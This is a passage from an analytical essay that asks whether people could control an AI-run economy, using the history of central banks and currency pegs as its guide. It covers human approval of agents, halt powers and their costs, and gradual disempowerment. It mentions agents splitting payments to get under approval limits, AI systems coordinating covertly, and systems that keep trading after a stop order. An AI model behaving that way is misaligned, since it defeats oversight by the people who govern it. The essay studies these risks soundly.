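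The system might also miss a real crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI is weakest at spotting crises, because it learns from past data and each crisis starts somewhere new. Before 2008, no authority had collected the data that would have shown how much risk banks were taking on mortgages. An authority that buys its AI from the same supplier as the banks may also miss the same risks they do. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend running several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data. But when those systems disagree during a panic, somebody has to take the time to choose between them.

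Automatic buying at a set price would have the same weakness as the Reserve Bank of Australia's yield target, because investors would sell heavily whenever bad news pushed a bond's value below that price. They might do so before officials could switch the buying off. Lending is safer, but the central bank could still lose money if the borrower fails and the collateral is worth less than the debt.

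Automatic support would make moral hazard worse in one respect. Central banks often keep investors guessing about when they will help, partly so that firms hold some cash of their own. Danielsson and Uthemann see this vagueness as a problem, because an AI system cannot learn a response that officials have never revealed, and it may pull its money out to be safe. Revealing the response would make AI investors less likely to pull out in a panic, but it would also let them calculate in advance how little cash they need. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest setting collateral requirements and haircuts beforehand. A haircut is the gap between what the collateral is worth and what the central bank will lend against it, so with a 20% haircut, a fund with £100 million of bonds could borrow £80 million. This protects the central bank against losses, but a fund that can always count on £80 million still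 has less reason to hold its own cash.

These objections are strongest against automatic purchases and against letting an AI system design the response. They are weaker against automatic lending to sound banks on strict terms, which would only modestly extend the standing facilities that central banks run today.

### Whether people would still decide

Regulators disagree about how closely people should supervise AI agents. The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 suggested requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the same month that relying on a person to approve everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". Firms made a similar point to the Bank in late 2025, and several suggested focusing more on testing systems and limiting what they can do (Bank of England, *Summary of AI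 roundtables*, 2026). Hong Kong's securities regulator also prefers controls that match the possible harm over human approval of every action.

A simple calculation supports Breeden's view. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the firm needs about 21 people working eight hours without a break. Requiring approval only for large transactions would reduce the work, but an agent barred from paying £1 million without permission could make two payments of £500,000 instead. In its final guidance, the FSB warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The FSB also dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" because, it says, agents do not reason as people do.

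Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a central bank could keep to the obvious compromise of letting AI advise and people decide. As the system performed well on routine questions, officials would come to trust it, and eventually nobody at the bank would be able to produce an alternative quickly enough. The committee would still vote, but if it rejected the advice, it would have to act without any analysis. Meng and Chen add that people lose skills they no longer practise, which would make it harder to return to human judgement even after the system had failed.

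Mistakes by AI systems also raise the question of who is accountable. A bank that loses access to central-bank lending because of an AI system's assessment may want to challenge the decision in court. The responsible officials would have to explain a decision they did not work out themselves, and the system may be unable to explain it in terms a judge could follow.

A central bank could leave more of the decision to people by limiting what its system does automatically. For example, its rules might allow the system to lend up to £10 billion for 24 hours, after which the loans would end unless a committee voted to extend them. People would set the limit in calm conditions and would have a day, rather than a few seconds, to consider what to do next. But if ending the loans would restart the run, the committee would have little choice. The limit would help only if officials used the 24 hours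 to find another way to keep the borrowers from failing, or to prepare for their failure.

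## How far the comparison extends to an AI-run economy

The history of central banks lends itself to two opposite arguments about whether people could control an economy run by AI systems. A pessimist might argue:

1. Central banks with full legal powers have lost to markets of human traders.
2. They lost because those markets were larger and faster than they were.
3. Markets run by AI systems would be larger and faster still.
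4. Controlling an AI-run economy is like defending a price against traders.

People would therefore lose to AI systems more often than central banks have lost to traders. An optimist might reply:

1. A few hundred officials at a central bank steer an economy that they do not run.
2. They can do so because everyone else needs money that only they can create.
3. An AI-run economy would also need something that only people could supply.
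4. People would be willing to withhold it.

A few officials could therefore steer an AI-run economy too.

### What the lost pegs show

Central banks have beaten traders in some cases and lost in others. France kept its peg in the same month that Britain lost its own, and Hong Kong kept its peg in 1998. The record therefore supports the claim that people could lose to AI systems, but not the stronger claim that they would.

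Size and speed also explain fewer of the defeats than the pessimistic argument requires. The Swiss National Bank and the British government both stopped defending their exchange rates while they still had the means to continue, because they would not accept the damage that continuing would do. Faster opponents would still matter, because they would leave officials less time to decide how much damage to accept.

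These examples understate the pessimist's case in one respect. The traders who beat the Bank of England were people, and British borrowers gained from the result. The economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. The blogger thezvi answers in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that no single body was in charge, but every economy needed people's cooperation, so a system that served them badly enough eventually had to change. An economy that no longer needed people's work would not face that pressure to change.

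The comparison with a peg is the weakest premise in the pessimist's argument. To hold a price, a central bank must buy whatever traders sell, so a bigger attack costs it more. A committee that forbids a payment does not have to buy anything, so refusing the payment a million times costs little more than refusing it once, provided the payment has to pass through a point the committee controls.

But a veto also achieves less. A committee could use one to stop an AI-run company from buying a power station, but not to make the company build the houses people want. Central banks' everyday success at steering and their broken currency pegs are therefore both weak evidence about whether a veto would work. Trading halts are a closer precedent. In March 2020 they stopped trading every time they were triggered, but they usually did not stop prices from falling.

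### Would AI-run firms still need the central bank's money?

A few hundred central bank officials can steer an economy only because many other people create demand for the currency they issue. Tax inspectors demand payment in crowns, judges order debtors to pay in them, and bailiffs seize the property of those who refuse. Anyone who owes taxes or debts in crowns has to obtain some, and the central bank influences what that costs.

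An AI-run firm would still need crowns if the state could tax it. Such a firm might buy and sell everything in a private token but still owe 20 million crowns in tax every three months. If it borrowed each payment for three months, a rise of one percentage point in the policy rate would cost it about 200,000 crowns a year. If it also had a variable-rate loan of 300 million crowns, the same rise would cost it another 3 million a year. Taxes alone could therefore keep crowns in use while giving the central bank little influence over the firm. For the central bank to have more influence, firms would also have to write their contracts in crowns, as Woodford's argument requires.

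The state would also have to be able to enforce the tax. A firm that consists of software can move abroad quickly, but it needs data centres, electricity and land somewhere, and a court can seize those. The firm may also rely on the courts to make customers pay, although software can do part of that job by holding collateral until a debt is settled. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and people would own. If an agent began to pursue a goal of its own, the owner would not want it to use the company's assets, but she could stop it only if she noticed.

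Experiments with today's models are only weak evidence of which money AI systems would choose. *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, put invented scenarios to 36 models. For saving over several years, the models chose bitcoin in 79% of answers and an ordinary currency in 6%. For payments, they chose stablecoins in 53.2%. One leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly chose stablecoins or bank payments, according to Gizmodo. None of these models had a tax bill or a supplier to pay, and they may have repeated what people write about bitcoin online. An agent that paid in dollar stablecoins would still be counting in dollars, the Fed's currency.

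Investors have taken the possibility seriously. Bloomberg's *AI’s Money Bots Are Here and Everyone Wants to Handle Their Cash* (2026) reports that one research firm's scenario, in which AI agents avoided card fees, wiped billions off the value of Visa, Mastercard and American Express in a day. But payments through x402, a system that lets AI agents pay for online services, have fallen considerably, and Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) suggests that incentives may have inflated the early figures.

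### One aim, many aims, or obedience

Currency traders have different aims. When some sell a currency, others buy it because the price has fallen, and a central bank can attract more buyers by raising its interest rate. The aims of AI systems might be more or less varied than those of traders.

AI systems might share an aim, or coordinate as if they did. In the run-or-stay game, separate investors may all stay with a peg of strength 0.45, but a coordinated group that made up half of them could break it whenever it chose. Traders usually attack as soon as they expect a profit, so officials find out fairly soon that a peg is weak. A coordinated group could instead cooperate for years until nobody could resist it, and officials would have learned very little from its good record. Currency markets offer no evidence on how likely this is.

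Unlike currency traders, AI systems might obey the authorities, but a system that obeys its owner does not necessarily obey the central bank. An AI system that obeyed a hedge fund in 1992 would have sold sterling. As thezvi points out, gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system followed its user's instructions. Obedience would help a committee only if AI systems put at least a few of its orders, such as an order to stop, above those of their owners. Regulators could require and test this, but a firm whose system kept trading while its rivals' systems stopped might make a lot of money.

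Officials would also have to understand what they were deciding. In 1992 Lamont could watch the pound on a screen, and the Bank's dealers could tell him how much they had spent. A committee overseeing an AI-run economy might have to ask an AI system whether anything was wrong and what a halt would do. If the committee could not check the answers, much of its power would pass to whoever built or trained that system. thezvi doubts that oversight is worth much when the overseers know that they slow everything down, are easy to replace and cannot judge the decisions.

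This objection applies more strongly to steering than to a veto. An exchange can stop trading after a 7% fall in prices without anyone knowing the cause. But people would still need some understanding to know when it was safe to restart.

### Halting payments for a day

In an imaginary country, AI systems run payments and trading, and a committee of nine has the legal right to stop them. On Monday morning the committee learns that the systems are moving deposits between firms in a way nobody can explain. It estimates a 10% chance that this will cost the public 50 billion crowns, an expected loss of 5 billion. Engineers need three days to find and fix any fault.

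If the committee stops everything, employers cannot pay the wages due that day. Lorries stay in their depots because the systems that order and pay for food cannot complete a purchase. Most households can manage until Tuesday, but shops are running out of fresh food by Wednesday, so the harm grows faster than the length of the halt.

| Length of halt | Total cost without a fallback, billion crowns | Total cost with a fallback, billion crowns |
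|---|---|---|
| One day | 3 | 1 |
| Two days | 13 | 2 |
| Three days | 53 | 4 |

The fallback is a simple system that people can run themselves. It might include payment cards that work offline, a way to repeat last month's wages, and staff who know how to order food by telephone. Without it, a halt would cost 53 billion crowns to avoid an expected loss of 5 billion, so the committee would be foolish to order one, even though the law allows it and the switch works. With the fallback, a halt is worth ordering because it costs 4 billion, less than the expected loss.

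The firms that run the systems can make the same calculation. Suppose a firm could earn 50 million crowns from a practice the committee has forbidden, but would lose 200 million in a three-day halt. It has reason to obey if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 25%. It can safely assume that the committee will not order a halt if there is no fallback. Once a fallback exists, the threat of a halt may be enough, as the ECB's promise to buy bonds was in 2012.

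Even without a fallback, the threat is credible if the danger is large enough. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 billion crowns would justify a halt that cost 53 billion. The threat is least credible against a series of small breaches, none of which would justify three days without wages or food. People could gradually lose control through such breaches.

A narrower power would suit small breaches better. The committee could stop large transfers between AI-run firms while letting wages and food payments continue. It would have to tell these payments apart, and a firm could try to disguise a forbidden transfer as wages.

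Accidental stoppages in November 2026 give a rough idea of the cost of a short halt. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and a software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, according to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*. Dagens PS's *Techprofilen slår larm* reports that Bernstein analysts put the cost of the grounding to airlines at $345 million, and that the outages set off panic buying of water and generators. The agency had traced the fault to a flood of data from two routers but had not announced an underlying cause, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026).

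These were faults in ordinary networks, not deliberate halts of an AI-run economy, and the $345 million excludes passengers' losses. The faults suggest that a rich country can get through a stoppage of a few hours, and that it may restart a system before anyone fully understands the failure.

A deliberate stoppage is harder to arrange because somebody has to choose it. In October, after researchers' AI systems had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, the American cybersecurity agency urged organisations to fix their systems or take them offline, but each organisation still had to decide whether it could manage without them.

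### A government that depends on AI firms

A government might forbid the committee to halt anything, for the same reason that an indebted government resists higher interest rates. If a government collects 400 billion crowns a year in tax, 100 billion of it from AI-run firms and their owners, a one-day halt costs it about 0.3 billion in revenue, while a permanent ban costs it 100 billion a year, a quarter of its tax revenue. Dependence on this revenue hardly weakens the threat of a short halt, but it makes a lasting ban very difficult.

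Dependence may also change whom the government listens to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented, and compares it to states that live on oil revenue. Such revenue does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. thezvi shares the broader worry but thinks taxation matters less than the state's need for people to do its work.

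California is an early example of financial dependence on AI. Tax withheld from stock pay at some of its biggest technology companies made up about 10% of the state's income-tax withholding in 2025, up from just over 6% three years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s growing dependence on AI tax revenue creates budget volatility* (2026). CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 budget relied largely on revenue from the AI boom to delay major cuts to healthcare.

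California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned in November that a stock market crash in 2027 would raise the state's annual deficits to over $30 billion (Los Angeles Times, *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California*, 2026). One of its analysts said that markets fall within hours or days, while the state sets its budget about 18 months ahead (Jefferson Public Radio, *California's budget outlook has improved, but state remains vulnerable to market downturn*, 2026).

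Any measure that lowered the price of AI companies' shares, including a serious attempt to restrict AI, would hurt this budget. That gives Californian politicians a reason to avoid such measures, but these figures do not show that they have done so. The state can reduce its dependence by saving in good years. In November voters allowed it to set aside up to 20% of its general tax revenue, twice the previous limit.

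For the United States as a whole, the investment is huge, but its effect on growth is disputed. Capital Economics forecasts that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies will spend around $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and that investment in information-processing equipment rose by 37.4%.

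But much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Estimates of AI's direct share of American growth in 2025 therefore range from 92% to "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020. The comparable rise during the 1990s internet boom was about 1.5% (Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*), and only a mild recession followed that boom.

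A slump in AI investment would probably hurt the economy, but not severely. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall would reduce growth by around 0.1 percentage points. A fall in share prices may matter more. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calculates that losing $10 trillion of share wealth would reduce consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks this would be unlikely to push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Technology firms have borrowed heavily for AI, according to Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*, so the damage could be worse if lenders also lost money.

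All these figures concern the building of AI systems and the price of AI companies, not the cost of switching off systems already in use. That cost could keep rising even if investment collapsed, because firms would go on using the data centres they had already built.

Politicians may still act on the largest estimates of AI's contribution to growth. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, wrote in May that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", according to Fortune (2026). He attributed 75% of first-quarter growth to AI. A government that believes this figure has a reason to avoid restricting AI, even if the figure is wrong.

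### Can people respond as problems emerge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later, when people will have powerful AI systems to help them, because a slow loss of influence leaves time to respond. The history of financial regulation partly supports this argument. Regulators tightened their rules after the crash of 2010 and the gilt crisis of 2022, and after each crisis they still had enough power to prepare for the next.

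thezvi agrees that asking a well-aligned AI system for a solution could work, but would not make it the main plan, because people may take irreversible steps first. Making extremely capable systems available to everyone could be one. Ecuador offers a milder example from monetary history. It could in principle bring back its own currency, but a government that announced this would risk a rush to withdraw dollars from the banks.

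The thesis is also limited by whether a loss of control can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost all realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary handover to it is not enough. By this standard, Britain lost its peg in 1992 but kept control of its economy, because it could choose a new monetary policy the next day.

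### Can delegation increase control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI system might get them more of what they want. In that case, refusing to hand over a decision could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a survey of the debate, cites a related proposal by Vacek that people should keep considerable but limited control over AI.

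Central banks are good evidence that delegation can work under certain conditions. When the British government stopped setting interest rates in 1997, it arguably gained a better chance of the low inflation it wanted. But the government kept the right to set the inflation target, anyone could compare the target with the published figures, and Parliament could take the power back. It would be harder to judge whether an AI-run economy served people well, since no single number measures that. If people relied on AI systems to judge this, they would need some way to check the answer.

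The notes also give a reason for optimism about cooperation, which is that only a few governments and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two countries each gain 5 a year from limiting what they hand over to AI. A country that breaks the agreement gains 12 in the first year, then 2 a year once the other responds. It has gained 16 after three years, compared with 15 from cooperating, but 18 after four years, compared with 20. Both countries therefore have reason to cooperate if they expect the arrangement to last at least four years, unless breaking the agreement would bring a lead so large that the other country could never respond.

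Even a few partners who talk constantly can fail to cooperate, as Britain and Germany did in 1992. The notes include a version of the thesis that their writer found more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and people adopt beliefs that excuse handing over more control.

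The greater worry in the notes is still a concentration of power in a few people, which they give a rough guess of being about ten times more likely than everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI. A credible halt would not protect against this and could make it worse, because nine people who could stop a country's wages and food deliveries would have great power over everyone else. Legislatures try to limit that kind of power in central banks with fixed terms and narrow goals, but President Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook shows that a government may challenge those limits.
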